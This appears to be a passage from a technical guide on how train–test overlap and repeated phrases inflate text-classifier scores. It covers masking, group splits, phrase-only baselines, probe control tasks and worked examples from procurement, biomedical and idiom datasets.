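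Pronouns also remain. "She" and "her husband" narrow down who PERSON is, and if only one woman occurs often in the training data, they may be enough to identify her. Masking the pronouns too would hide these clues but make it harder to follow who did what.

The rest of the text can identify an item even after every mention of its name is masked. If all ten sentences about Norvane call it "the Oulu-based pump maker", a classifier can memorise that description as easily as the name.

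Language models are particularly good at recognising such descriptions, because the company or event may have appeared in their pre-training data. In *Thinking Fast, Trading Late*, Dehkordi, Parvini and colleagues (2026) removed company names, stock symbols, people, dates and price moves from financial news, then asked models to pick the company from four in the same sector. Three commercial models were right in 62–74% of cases, against a baseline of 28%. A smaller open model was right in 32%, so whether a mask works can depend on the model.

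Dates are also hard to hide. In *Uncovering Salience-Driven Dynamics in Consumer Confidence with Generative Social Simulation* (2026), a language model received undated snapshots of prices, policy settings and headlines from 147 different months, and it named the exact month in 81% of queries. This doesn't prove that the model used its memory of those months to make forecasts, and the study's own tests found no sign that it did.

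Masking worked much better in *From Knowing to Doing* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that trade stocks. Attempts to recover both the stock and the date succeeded at most 1.5% of the time. Recovering both is harder than picking one company out of four, so the figures aren't directly comparable. The benchmark also goes beyond search and replace by keeping each stock's alias the same within a run, changing it for the next run, and masking whatever the agent's tools return, so a real name never appears in a search result.

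Repeated sentences are a separate problem, and masking can make it worse. For example, masking turns both "Maria Keller joined Norvane in 2019" and "David Okoro joined Belcor in 2019" into "PERSON joined ORGANIZATION in 2019". If one is in the training set and the other is in the test set, the classifier is tested on a sentence it was trained on. The search for duplicates and near-duplicates therefore needs to run again on the masked text. Masking also doesn't remove other links between examples. In AIMed, a collection of texts about protein interactions, the protein names are masked, but scores still fall when the split keeps whole documents together.

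### Masking, a group split, or both

Measuring performance on new items still requires a group split, because nobody can be sure that the mask hid everything. Masking is better treated as a setting to choose when building the classifier. Developers can train one version with the mask and one with names and type labels, compare them on a validation set whose items are absent from training, and keep the better one. The group split then gives a fair score for the chosen version.

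| Situation | Mask? | Group split? |
|---|---|---|
| New names in use, and the old names' links to labels are accidental | Yes, with types if available | Yes |
| New names in use, and names carry evidence that transfers | No, but add type labels | Yes |
| The repeated phrase is itself the evidence, as with symptoms | No | Yes, if new phrases will occur |
| The same names in use, with labels that stay the same | No | No |
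| The same names in use, but their labels may change | Try it | By time period instead |
| Grouping joins nearly all the data | Try it | By the most revealing item, with the remaining overlap reported |

In the first two rows, it may be hard to tell whether the names carry useful evidence until the two versions are compared on the validation set. If they score about the same, the unmasked version is usually better, because it doesn't depend on a second program finding every name correctly. But if the classifier must not use names at all, for example because a company's rating should depend on what it reports and not on who it is, the mask stays even if it lowers the score, and someone should check how often the remaining text still identifies the company.

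## Testing whether a classifier relies on the phrase

The gap between a classifier's scores under a random split and a group split shows how much the overlap raised the score. Neither this gap nor separate scores for seen and novel items show which part of the text the classifier uses, because a classifier can rely on the phrase alone even when the phrase is new to it. Four kinds of test check more directly whether the classifier relies on the phrase, but each can give a false positive or a false negative.

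### Training on the phrase alone

If a classifier that reads only the phrase scores about as well as one that reads the whole text, a good score on that dataset doesn't require reading anything else. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, describe the procedure for any baseline that reads only part of the input:

1. Choose the part to keep, in this case the phrase.
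2. Cut every training and test example down to that part.
3. Train a new model from scratch on the shortened training examples.
4. Test it on the shortened test examples.

Levy and colleagues used such a baseline on five datasets of word pairs, in which a classifier decides whether the first word implies the second, as "cat" implies "animal". Using a random split, they first trained a classifier on only the identity of the second word, the category word. It had no information about the word's meaning, so it could only memorise. They then added word vectors and trained again. The table compares the F1 scores with those of a program that always answers "yes", which are calculated from the share of true pairs in each dataset.

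| Dataset | Pairs | Always "yes" | Category word only | Word vectors added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLESS | 14,547 | 0.168 | 0.960 | 0.960 |
| Levy 2014 | 12,602 | 0.140 | 0.302 | 0.370 |
| Kotlerman 2010 | 2,940 | 0.461 | 0.346 | 0.437 |
| Baroni 2012 | 2,770 | 0.667 | 0.638 | 0.802 |
| Turney 2014 | 1,692 | 0.704 | 0.644 | 0.747 |

On the three largest datasets, the word vectors add less than 10 points, which Levy and colleagues take as evidence that much of the full classifiers' success is memorisation. BLESS is very strong evidence because its category words repeat often. In *Hypernyms under Siege*, Shwartz, Santus and Schlechtweg (2016) counted only 129 different ones in 1,185 true pairs. The Kotlerman result is much weaker evidence, because both classifiers score below the program that always answers "yes". A phrase-only score is hard to interpret without a trivial baseline like this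 for comparison.

Levy and colleagues also ran a version of the test under a lexical split, giving the classifier the category word's vector instead of its identity. On four of the five datasets, it scored within 5 points of the best classifier that could use both words (on BLESS, 0.637 against 0.665). Memorised labels can't explain this, since every test word was new. The classifiers had apparently learned what category words are like in general and made little use of the other word.

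The phrase-only baseline is therefore worth running under both splits. If it does well under the random split but no better than chance under the group split, it was memorising phrases. If it does well under both, the phrases carry information that transfers to new ones. This may be a flaw, as in the word pairs, where the task is to compare two words, but the information may also be what the classifier should use, as with the symptom phrases in Bayizere's messages.

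A high phrase-only score shows that a classifier could ignore the rest of the text, but the full classifier is a different model and may not do so. Evidence for this comes from natural language inference, the task of deciding whether a hypothesis follows from a premise, contradicts it or does neither. In *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't* (2022), Srikanth and Rudinger found that a model that read only the hypothesis was right 70% of the time on SNLI, a dataset of 570,000 such pairs, while one that read both sentences was right 91% of the time. They took 300 examples that a simpler model had labelled correctly, usually without needing the premise, and rewrote each premise so that the correct label changed. For instance, they changed the setting of a premise about a girl on an ox from a green field to the Sahara, which made the hypothesis that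 she was riding in a desert true.

A model that ignored the premise would give the same answer after the premise changed. The full model gave the correct new answer in about 73% of cases, so it was usually using the premise. It did much worse when the change turned a neutral pair into one where the hypothesis follows from the premise, getting only 42% of those correct.

The baseline can also miss a shortcut. Feng and colleagues built a version of SNLI with a code word in each premise and another in each hypothesis. Neither code word predicts the label by itself, but together they determine it. A model given both sentences can therefore label every example correctly from the code words alone, which a model given only one sentence can't do. In a clinic's data, a symptom phrase and the name of a clinic could combine in the same way.

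Feng and colleagues found a milder case in the real SNLI data. A model that read only the hypothesis was right 70.1% of the time, and adding the last noun of the premise raised this to 74.6%. With the extra word "camera", the model correctly labeled "The young boy is crying" as contradicting the premise. Similar training examples described children smiling at cameras.

### Mismatched pairs

If each example has two parts that the classifier should compare, another test is to recombine parts from different examples. Levy and colleagues took the true pairs in the test set, such as (banana, fruit) and (dog, animal), and combined each first word with the category words of other pairs. The resulting pairs, such as (banana, animal), should nearly all be false. They measured the share of these pairs that the classifier accepted, which they called match error, and compared it with recall on the true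 pairs.

A classifier that compares the two words should have high recall and low match error. Across all their classifiers and datasets, Levy and colleagues found that

match error = 0.935 × recall

A classifier that accepted 80% of the true pairs would therefore accept about 75% of the mismatched ones. They also ran this test under the lexical split, so separating the training and test vocabularies had not forced the classifiers to compare the words.

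The reason is in the arithmetic of the classifiers. One of them was a linear support vector machine, which scores a new pair by its similarity to certain training pairs. If the new pair has word vectors x and y and a training pair has xₛ and yₛ, and the input is simply the two vectors one after the other, the similarity (called the kernel) is

K = x·xₛ + y·yₛ

The first term is the similarity between the two first words and the second is the similarity between the two category words. The classifier multiplies K by a weight wₛ for each training pair, adds up the results and adds a constant c. Collecting the terms gives

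score(x, y) = x·(Σ wₛxₛ) + y·(Σ wₛyₛ) + c

So the score is one number that depends only on x plus another that depends only on y. Nothing in it multiplies x by y, which means the classifier can't measure whether the two words have anything to do with each other. It follows that

score(banana, animal) + score(dog, fruit) = score(banana, fruit) + score(dog, animal)

Suppose the classifier accepts pairs that score above zero. If it accepts both true pairs, the right-hand side is positive, so at least one of the two false pairs must also score above zero, and the classifier accepts it too. No amount of training data can change this. The same holds for logistic regression on these vectors and for classifiers that use the difference y − x as input.

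A quadratic classifier could in principle learn to compare the words, because squaring K produces products of x and y, so Levy and colleagues go too far when they say that polynomial kernels have the same flaw. The ones they trained evidently didn't learn this, since the 0.935 line fits them too. Kernels that directly include the similarity of x and y lowered the slope from 0.935 to 0.618, which still means accepting about 49 mismatched pairs for every 80 true ones. The kernel they designed for this purpose had a higher F1 than the linear one on three datasets and a lower F1 on the other two.

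Shwartz, Santus and Schlechtweg repeated the test on BLESS with 139 mismatched pairs, such as (rifle, animal) and (salmon, weapon). Their best trained classifier accepted 121 of them. Its average precision over its 100 highest-ranked pairs, which is 1 if all of them are true, fell from 0.995 to 0.575 when they added the mismatched pairs to the test. The same score rose from 0.818 to 0.882 for a formula that compares the contexts of the two words without training on labelled pairs.

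They also disagree with Levy and colleagues about the effect of a lexical split, which reduced their own classifiers' accuracy only slightly. They attribute this to a larger training set, since they discarded only about 30% of the pairs instead of half. They suggest that a classifier trained on "device" can recognise the similar word "appliance" as a typical category. If so, a classifier can score well under a group split without having learned the task, because it could handle new words and still label a salmon as a weapon.

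The test depends on the mismatched pairs being false. Swapping the categories in (sparrow, bird) and (robin, animal) gives two true pairs, so a classifier that accepts them is correct. In *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*, Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023) checked by hand whether the label changed as expected in 50 recombined examples from each of several datasets. It did for 92–100% of the examples in ten datasets, but for only 70% in SNLI. SNLI's rate was lower because its sentences come from image captions and often mention "a man" or "a woman", so two unrelated captions can seem to contradict each other about the same person. Elazar and colleagues therefore left SNLI out.

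Their version of the test works on any task with two-part inputs. It replaces one part with the same part from another example and counts how often the model changes an answer that depended on the two being related. Their fine-tuned models changed such answers at least 97% of the time on RTE, a small inference dataset, but only 47–82% of the time on MNLI, a much larger one. On reading comprehension, models given only part of the input beat always guessing the most common answer by 32–71 points, yet models given the full input changed their answers over 95% of the time. This is further evidence that we can't infer what the full model does from a strong partial-input baseline.

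Passing the test doesn't prove understanding either. A model that only counts the words two sentences share would pass easily, because randomly paired sentences share few words. The result is meaningless for a model that always gives the same answer, so researchers also have to report the ordinary score.

The equivalent test for single texts with a repeated phrase is to move the phrase into texts that should get a different label. For example, if a company's training sentences were all labelled A, a tester can put its name into test sentences whose wording indicates B. If the predictions change to A, the classifier is relying on the name. The replacement tests on TACRED used random names, whereas this test uses a name that had a known label in training.

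### Hiding the phrase or its context

A fuller version of the phrase-only baseline uses three models, one trained on the whole text, one on the phrase alone, and one on the text with the phrase hidden. Masking the phrase is only a diagnostic here.

Boisson, Espinosa-Anke and Camacho-Collados (2023), in *Construction Artifacts in Metaphor Identification Datasets*, did this with BERT on datasets for deciding whether an expression is metaphorical. For example, "dark" is a metaphor in "a dark age" but not in "I like dark colors". They used a random split and a lexical split by expression. The scores are macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the two labels, out of 100.

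| Dataset | Random split: full text | Phrase only | Context only | Lexical split: full text | Phrase only | Context only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CARD_N, sentences written for psychology experiments | 87.4 | 41.2 | 85.8 | 89.6 | 49.1 | 86.7 |
| TroFi, 50 verbs in newspaper text | 88.3 | 70.2 | 84.3 | 81.2 | 55.8 | 77.3 |
| IDIX, idioms | 93.8 | 85.2 | 84.5 | 75.3 | 62.4 | 73.8 |
| PIE, idioms | 94.9 | 94.3 | 86.2 | 87.1 | 87.5 | 74.5 |
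| VUAC_DO, sampled from an annotated corpus | 75.5 | 77.4 | 62.8 | 74.0 | 74.4 | 58.6 |
| VUAC_BO, sampled from the same corpus | 85.4 | 63.3 | 75.9 | 82.0 | 64.5 | 72.4 |

On IDIX, the phrase-only model loses 23 points when the test expressions are new, which suggests that much of its score under the random split probably came from memorised labels. On PIE, it loses only 7 points and still matches the full model. Something in the phrases themselves must indicate the label, perhaps because idioms keep a more fixed form than literal uses do.

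Leakage lowers the score on CARD_N. The dataset has two sentences for each expression, one literal and one metaphorical. If the literal sentence is in the training set, the test sentence with the same expression is always metaphorical, so a model that memorises the label gets it wrong. The phrase-only model had an accuracy of 44.5% under the random split and exactly 50% under the lexical split. A phrase-only score below chance is therefore also a sign of overlap.

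The last two rows come from the VU Amsterdam corpus, in which annotators marked every metaphorical word in a collection of British texts. Boisson and colleagues conclude that sampling carefully from such a corpus reduces the problem. For their own sample, VUAC_BO, they took literal examples wherever they could from expressions that also occur as metaphors, so that the expression alone would be a poor guide to the label. The full model beats the better of the two partial models by about 9.5 points under both splits. The phrase-only model still scores 63–65 on a task with two almost equally common labels, so the shortcut is weaker but still present.

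The phrase-only model does slightly better than the full one on VUAC_DO, another team's sample from the same corpus. So using natural text isn't enough to prevent the shortcut, which depends on how the dataset's builders choose the examples for each label.

A high context-only score is harder to interpret. Boisson and colleagues treat it as a sign of bias in how researchers built the datasets, which is plausible for sentences written for an experiment. But a person would also use the context to tell whether "rock the boat" is about sailing. The score doesn't distinguish legitimate clues from accidental ones, so someone has to read examples that the context-only model gets right.

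Low scores also need careful interpretation. The context-only model had a macro-F1 of 40 on CHAK, a dataset of 468 sentences. CHAK consists of sets of three nearly identical sentences with different verbs, two metaphorical and one literal. With the verb hidden, the three look almost the same, and the model labeled every sentence metaphorical. This produces the low macro-F1 even though 67% of the labels are correct.

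### Random labels for probes

A probe is a small classifier trained on a language model's activations, the numbers the model computes while processing a text. Researchers use probes to find out what information the activations contain. A probe that predicts each word's part of speech may be using grammatical information that the language model computed from the sentence. The activations also identify the word, so the probe may instead have memorised that "walk" is usually a verb.

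Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measure how easily a probe can memorise a label for each word. They randomly assign every word in the vocabulary one of the 45 part-of-speech labels used in the real task, and the word keeps that label wherever it occurs. Then they train the same kind of probe on these labels. Because the labels are unrelated to grammar, the probe can only do well by recognising words and memorising their labels. Selectivity is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on this control task.

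They tested probes on ELMo, an early language model:

| Probe | Part of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| The same, with 40% dropout | 97.5% | 93.4% | 4.1 |
| Neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The linear probe and the large network perform almost equally well on the real task, but the network is far better at memorising. The network's 97.3% is therefore weaker evidence that ELMo represents grammar. Making the network much smaller helped here, but dropout didn't.

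Selectivity can also change how a model's layers compare. A linear probe was more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% versus 96.6%), but less selective (26.0 versus 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer may score higher only because it makes each word's identity easier to recover.

The dataset of companies with coin-toss labels is a control task for names. Researchers can make a similar one from any dataset with repeated phrases by giving each phrase a random label and applying it to every row with that phrase. They then retrain the classifier on these labels under a random split. The split has to be random because every classifier would score at chance on these labels under a group split.

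A classifier that scores highly on random labels can memorise, but it may still have learned the real task properly. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task doesn't resemble language, since "love" is always a noun or always a verb in it, and the best model for it is a pure memoriser. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports contradictory results from two tests. Its probe scored 74.5% on random labels, which would make it the least selective of those compared, but the other test suggested the opposite. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes measuring how compactly the labels can be described given the activations, so that a long list of memorised labels makes the description longer.

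The random labels should be assigned to whatever the probe could memorise, which isn't always a word. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict which internal states from a model's written-out reasoning will lead to the right answer when copied elsewhere. Early states succeed more often than late ones, so a probe could do well just by detecting a state's position. One control gives all states at a position the same random label. The other shuffles the real labels among the states at each position, which keeps each position's success rate but removes any other pattern. All 50 main probes did better on the real labels than on the shuffled ones. Shuffling labels within each phrase would also work, but only for phrases whose rows don't all have the same label.

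### Splitting a probe's data by person or by question

Probes that detect false answers from language models face the same problem on a larger scale. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (Tong, Bai and colleagues, 2026) uses ScientistQA, where each question describes a scientist and the model chooses between two names. A detector then predicts whether the model chose correctly. Each scientist has about three questions, so under a random split most test questions have another question about the same scientist in training. If the model is often wrong about one scientist, the detector can learn to predict an error on any question about that scientist.

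They compared two detectors on a Llama model's answers. One blanks out words in the question and measures how the model's preference between the two names changes, and it also uses some compressed activations. The other is a probe on the activations alone, based on Aiersilan's *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026). The scores are AUROC (also called AUC), which measures how well a detector ranks correct answers above wrong ones.

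| Questions | Detector | Split by person | Split by question | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model knows the facts | Blanking out words | 0.908 | 0.917 | 0.009 |
| Model knows the facts | Probe | 0.765 | 0.904 | 0.139 |
| All | Blanking out words | 0.794 | 0.819 | 0.025 |
| All | Probe | 0.626 | 0.808 | 0.182 |

On questions where the model knows the facts, the two detectors look almost equal under the question split but are 14 points apart under the person split. The paper's figures are inconsistent, though. Its text gives the probe 0.730 instead of 0.765 under the person split, which would make the gap 17 points. It also reports results from this comparison for two other language models, while stating that the comparison wasn't completed for them.

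The two columns differ in evaluation procedure as well as in the split. The person-split scores come from five-fold cross-validation, while the question-split scores are averages over separate test sets, each with 20% of the questions. Combining the predictions of five separately trained detectors can lower AUROC, because a score of 0.7 from one detector may mean the same as 0.6 from another. Tong and colleagues therefore say only that the larger gain is compatible with leakage. The first detector gained only 0.009 under the same change, so the change of procedure probably explains little of the probe's 0.139 gain, unless it affects the two detectors very differently.

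*LLM Hallucination Detection via Low-rank Multilinear Decomposition* (2026) found a similar range when answers to the same question could fall on both sides of the split. With ten answers per question and a quarter of all answers in the test set, the probability that a question appears on both sides is 1 − 0.75¹⁰ − 0.25¹⁰, or about 94%. Splitting the answers this way raised AUROC by between less than one point and over 13 points, depending on the detector and dataset, compared with keeping each question's answers together. The training and test sets were almost the same size either way, so a reader couldn't have told from the reported totals which split was used.

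A probe can also be compared with a classifier given only the text. *PARALLAX* (2026) does this for detectors with an AUROC above 0.85, and flags any within 0.05 of the text-only score as possibly relying on surface wording. As with the phrase-only baseline, a small gap shows that the wording alone is enough to score about as well. Finding out whether the probe used the wording takes a further test, such as rewording the answers without changing whether they are true.

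## How much leakage raises text-classification scores

A random split can raise a classifier's score by less than one percentage point or by more than ten, depending on the data and the model. The increases in Gupta's study of purchase records span much of this range, and the study's figures are detailed enough to work out where the inflation comes from.

### Purchase records from two US states

The task is to read one line of a purchase record, such as "MISC PLUMBING SUPPLIES BLDG 4", and give it a code from UNSPSC, a standard list of goods and services. The codes have four levels, from about 50 broad segments down to thousands of specific commodities. Gupta used 1,258,167 lines that two state governments had published, with codes their own buyers had chosen.

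| Dataset | Usable lines | Text | Commodity codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| California purchase orders, fiscal years 2012–13 to 2014–15 | 343,484 | Short item names, median 19 characters | 13,399 |
| Washington agencies' purchases through Amazon, fiscal years 2018 to 2026 | 914,683 | Full product titles | 2,629 |

Only 365,085 of the Washington lines have a code at the most specific level, and the Washington scores below are for these lines.

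Gupta split each dataset in four ways and counted how many test rows had text that also occurred in training:

| Split | California | Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 60.7% | 61.2% |
| By item text | 0% | 0% |
| By time, with later periods as the test | about 52% | about 27% |
| By supplier | about 45% | about 42% |

Two texts count as the same here if they differ only in capitals, punctuation or spacing. Requiring an exact match lowers the random-split figures only slightly, to 54.7% and 60.6%.

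One of the classifiers was naive Bayes, a simple method that learns how often each word occurs with each code. Under the random split of the California data, it gave the right commodity code for 56.0% of seen rows and 31.9% of novel ones. Gupta trained every model on at most 200,000 rows, which reduced the share of seen test rows to 58.2%. The overall score is the average of the two figures, weighted by their shares of the test set:

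0.582 × 56.0 + 0.418 × 31.9 = 45.9

Someone using the classifier would get 45.9% only if their mix of seen and novel rows matched the test set's. The score gap between seen and novel rows is wider for specific codes (24.1 points for commodities) than for broad ones (20.6 points for segments).

### Why the group split gives 40.8% and not 31.9%

Naive Bayes scores 40.8% when the split is by item text, which makes every test row novel, compared with about 31.9% on the other set of novel rows. The scores differ because the two sets contain different kinds of item.

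Under a random split, an item bought several times usually has a copy in the training set, so the test rows with unseen text are mostly items bought only once. A split by text keeps all of an item's rows together, so its test set has the normal share of popular items.

By Gupta's counts, 54.1% of rows in the California data repeat an earlier text, so the number of distinct texts is 45.9% of the number of rows. Under the full random split, 39.3% of test rows were novel. Both figures can hold only if between 35% and 39% of all rows are one-off purchases. One-offs therefore make up roughly nine in ten of the novel rows under the random split, but fewer than four in ten of the test rows under the split by text.

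One-off purchases seem to be harder to classify. If naive Bayes gets about 32% of them right under either split, and they are 37% of the test rows, its accuracy on repeated items that it has never seen must be about

(40.8 − 0.37 × 31.9) / 0.63 = 46%

It gets 56% right when it has seen the item. Having seen the item therefore accounts for only about 10 of the 24 points between seen and novel rows. The other 14 come from the novel rows being harder. This is a rough estimate, but it shows why the gap is a poor measure of inflation.

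A random split rarely removes every copy of a repeated text from the training set, so it leaves more distinct texts there than a split by text does. Gupta's suggestion that splitting by text also helps by leaving a more varied training set therefore seems unlikely to be right.

### Inflation by model

The table shows accuracy at the commodity level for six methods. The two nearest-neighbour methods find the most similar training line and copy its code. One compares words, and the other compares sentence embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. The centroid method averages the training lines for each code and picks the code with the closest average. DistilBERT is a small pre-trained language model with 67 million parameters, which Gupta trained further on this task.

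| Method | California, random | By text | Inflation | Washington, random | By text | Inflation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the commonest code | 3.7 | 4.1 | −0.4 | 4.1 | 4.6 | −0.5 |
| Centroid | 23.3 | 21.9 | 1.3 | 73.0 | 69.8 | 3.2 |
| Naive Bayes | 45.9 | 40.8 | 5.1 | 78.9 | 76.4 | 2.5 |
| DistilBERT | 43.8 | 40.4 | 3.4 | 87.1 | 83.0 | 4.1 |
| Nearest neighbour, embeddings | 45.9 | 39.7 | 6.2 | 88.7 | 81.2 | 7.5 |
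| Nearest neighbour, words | 43.0 | 34.5 | 8.6 | 87.5 | 79.5 | 8.0 |

(Some differences don't match the rounded scores exactly because they were calculated before rounding.)

Always guessing the most common code can't benefit from leakage, so its small negative figures show how much scores can shift just because the two test sets contain different rows. Nearest neighbour has the highest inflation, as expected, because it returns the stored code whenever the same text is in the training set. The centroid method averages each line with all the others that share its code, so a single repeated line has little influence.

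These differences are large enough to change which model looks best. In Washington, word-based nearest neighbour and DistilBERT score almost the same under the random split, at 87.5% and 87.1%. DistilBERT leads by 3.6 points under the split by text, 3.5 by time and 2.3 by supplier. Embedding-based nearest neighbour beats DistilBERT by 1.6 points under the random split but loses by 1.8 under the split by text. Gupta trained DistilBERT only once per split, so some of these differences could be due to chance in training.

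In California, the random split also makes DistilBERT's lead over word-based nearest neighbour look smaller. The lead is 0.7 points under the random split and 5.9 points under the split by text. Naive Bayes has the best score under all four splits, though the embedding method ties with it under the random split.

Inflation varies so much by model that there is no standard amount to subtract from a published score. Someone who has only the random-split result has to run the evaluation again to find the score without leakage.

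### A ceiling from conflicting labels

Buyers sometimes give the same text different codes. Suppose ten lines contain only the words "office supplies", and six of them have one code, three have another and one has a third. A classifier that reads only the text has to give all ten the same answer, so it can get at most six right. Applying this to every text gives the highest accuracy that any text-only classifier could reach on the dataset:

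ceiling = (1/N) × Σ over texts of (number of rows with that text's most common code)

where N is the number of rows. Calculating it requires no model. Gupta found:

| Dataset | Rows whose text has more than one commodity code | Ceiling, commodities | Ceiling, segments |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | 47.6% | 79.4% | 89.2% |
| Washington | 6.9% | 98.4% | 99.2% |

A score of 78% would be almost perfect on the California data and mediocre on the Washington data. Gupta mentions an earlier segment-level result of 90% for GPT-4 on a restricted part of the California data. No classifier that reads only the item text could reach 90% on the full dataset, so that result is weak evidence about performance on it.

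The ceiling is an optimistic estimate because it counts every text that appears only once as a correct answer. Some of the conflict also comes from California publishing only the first code when a purchase order had several, rather than from buyers disagreeing, so two different codes for the same text may both be valid. A classifier that also reads the supplier's name or the department could exceed the ceiling.

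Weighting each row by the money spent raises California's ceiling to 97.4%, but this figure is not meaningful. One commodity code accounts for 70.4% of the $150.7 billion in the data, and the weighted test set has an effective sample size of about 20 rows. Almost two thirds of the money is in rows whose text occurs only once, where no conflict is possible.

### A comparison with a product in use

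Gupta also compared the benchmark with SpendSide, a commercial product that three organisations were trying out on 920,927 purchase lines. SpendSide first looks for an exact match among items the organisation has already coded, and uses a model only if it finds none. The items that reach the model therefore resemble the novel rows under a random split.

In one month, reviewers considered 1,084 of the model's suggestions and accepted 351 unchanged (32.4%, 95% interval 29.7% to 35.2%). On novel California rows, naive Bayes scored 31.9% and embedding-based nearest neighbour scored 34.8%. Both scores are within that interval, but the random-split scores of 45.9% are far above it.

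This is weak evidence that the benchmark predicts real performance. Each organisation has its own categories, so SpendSide's model performs a different task from the benchmark's, and a reviewer's acceptance of a suggestion is a different measure from a match with a recorded code. The three organisations' acceptance rates differ by about nine points, with one below both benchmark figures and another above both, so only the pooled rate matches the benchmark closely. Gupta founded the company that makes SpendSide, and no independent party checked the figures. The paper discloses this and calls the comparison corroboration rather than validation.

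The comparison of splits uses public data and published code, so it doesn't depend on SpendSide. But it did change the product, where exact matching against old records replaced a design that relied on text alone. The share of lines with a code rose from about half to over 98%, mostly through these matches.

### Protein interactions and other benchmarks

Elangovan and colleagues had measured leakage on several public datasets five years earlier. Their clearest result is for AIMed, where a classifier decides whether a text describes an interaction between two proteins. A sentence that names four proteins produces six examples, one for each pair, and they differ only in which two proteins are marked. A random split will usually put some of the six in the training set and others in the test set.

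They ran ten-fold cross-validation twice with each of three models, first assigning examples to folds at random and then keeping all the examples from a document in the same fold. The scores are F1, out of 100.

| Model | Random split | Split by document | Inflation |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiLSTM, a network that reads the words in order | 71.7 | 58.7 | 13.0 |
| Convolutional network | 69.9 | 56.1 | 13.8 |
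| BioBERT, a language model pre-trained on biomedical text | 77.9 | 64.4 | 13.5 |

Because placeholders hid the protein names, the leak must come from the rest of the text. Based on shared words, the average similarity between a test example and its closest training example was 97 out of 100 under the random split and 67 under the split by document. Based on shared three-word sequences, the similarity fell from 73 to 21.

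The three models lose almost the same amount, unlike Gupta's models. The two older models had published scores of 76.9 and 77.6, which Elangovan and colleagues couldn't reproduce even with a random split, so comparing these scores with the published ones would exaggerate the effect of leakage. For the BiLSTM, about 5 of the 18 points between the published score and the document-split score are unrelated to the split.

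For four other datasets, they kept the existing test set, grouped its examples into bands by similarity to the closest training example, and measured BERT's performance in each band. The percentages in brackets are shares of the test set.

| Dataset | Measure | Below 0.25 | 0.25 to 0.5 | 0.5 to 0.75 | 0.75 and above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChEMU, chemical names in patents | F1 | none | 85.6 (10%) | 93.7 (60%) | 96.7 (30%) |
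| BC2GM, gene names | F1 | 74.5 (20%) | 82.4 (74%) | 87.1 (5%) | 78.5 (1%) |
| BC3ACT, texts about protein interactions | F1 | 56.4 (47%) | 59.9 (51%) | 63.0 (2%) | none |
| BC3ACT | Accuracy | 85.8 | 78.8 | 77.5 | none |
| SST2, favourable or unfavourable film reviews | Accuracy | 85.0 (1%) | 93.4 (67%) | 92.7 (29%) | 96.8 (4%) |

Scores mostly rise with similarity, but there are exceptions, such as the drop in the top band for BC2GM. That band has only 47 of the 5,000 test sentences, many of them fragments such as "Copyright 1999 Academic Press." The drop comes from six sentences that also occur word for word in the training data. BERT still missed genes in these six, so it evidently hadn't memorised them.

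On BC3ACT, accuracy falls as the test texts become more similar to the training data, even though F1 improves. Elangovan and colleagues suggest that the mix of labels causes this. Half of the training texts are about protein interactions, compared with 910 of the 6,000 test texts, and those 910 resemble the training data slightly more than the others do. The proportions of the two labels therefore differ between similarity bands.

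For SST2, the low score in the first band is based on about 1% of the test sentences. When the researchers divided the test set into four equal parts by similarity, accuracy hardly changed (92.8%, 93.2%, 94.1% and 92.9%). Their similarity measure also doesn't account for what the shared words mean. It counts "it's still not a good movie" as a perfect match for the training example "good movie", though a classifier that copied that example's label would get the sentence wrong.

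Comparing similarity bands has the same weakness as comparing seen and novel rows. The test examples differ, and those that resemble the training data may be easier even without leakage. The AIMed result is stronger evidence because every example is tested under both splits.

### Idioms that the model has or hasn't met

An experiment on idioms comes closer to isolating the effect of a repeated phrase. Tayyar Madabushi, Gow-Smith and colleagues (2022), in *SemEval-2022 Task 2*, describe a competition to decide whether an expression such as "old hat" is idiomatic or literal in a given sentence. The test set has 2,342 examples in English, Portuguese and Galician, and the competition had two settings:

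- In the zero-shot setting, none of the test expressions occurred in the 4,491 training examples.
- In the one-shot setting, the organisers added 349 examples, with one idiomatic and one literal use of each test expression where they had both.

The organisers' baseline, a multilingual version of BERT, had a macro-F1 of 0.654 in the zero-shot setting and 0.865 in the one-shot setting. The one-shot setting had 8% more training data and a score 21 points higher, but the settings also differed in other ways. In the zero-shot setting, the baseline read the sentence with the expression and the sentences before and after it. In the one-shot setting, it read only the sentence with the expression, and the expression was repeated as a second input. The zero-shot training data also had no Galician examples, and the score rose most for Galician, from 0.507 to 0.816.

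Tan (2022), in *HiJoNLP at SemEval-2022 Task 2*, used the same method in both settings, classifying each example from the model's internal representation of the expression. With multilingual BERT, the same configurations still improved by about 11 to 15 points, and by about 10 to 14 points in English, which had thousands of training examples in either setting. So the change of inputs and the missing Galician data probably explain part of the baseline's 21-point rise, but most of it seems to come from having examples of the test expressions.

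The 349 added examples cover 250 expressions from the development and test sets. If no expression had more than two, 99 had both an idiomatic and a literal example, and 151 had only one example. Having both should make it useless to memorise a single label for an expression. The other 151 probably lacked a second example because expressions such as "insurance company" are nearly always used in the same way. For these, a lookup table needs only one labelled example to get most of the test sentences right. The competition results don't show how much of the rise came from memorising labels rather than learning to distinguish an expression's two uses.

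The teams' ranking also changed between settings. One team came 17th in the zero-shot setting with 0.649 and second in the one-shot with 0.935. The zero-shot winner improved only from 0.890 to 0.902 in the one-shot setting and came fifth there. Tayyar Madabushi and colleagues conclude that the two settings need different abilities. The more successful zero-shot systems generally used techniques that discourage memorisation, such as dropout, while the best one-shot systems tended to be larger.

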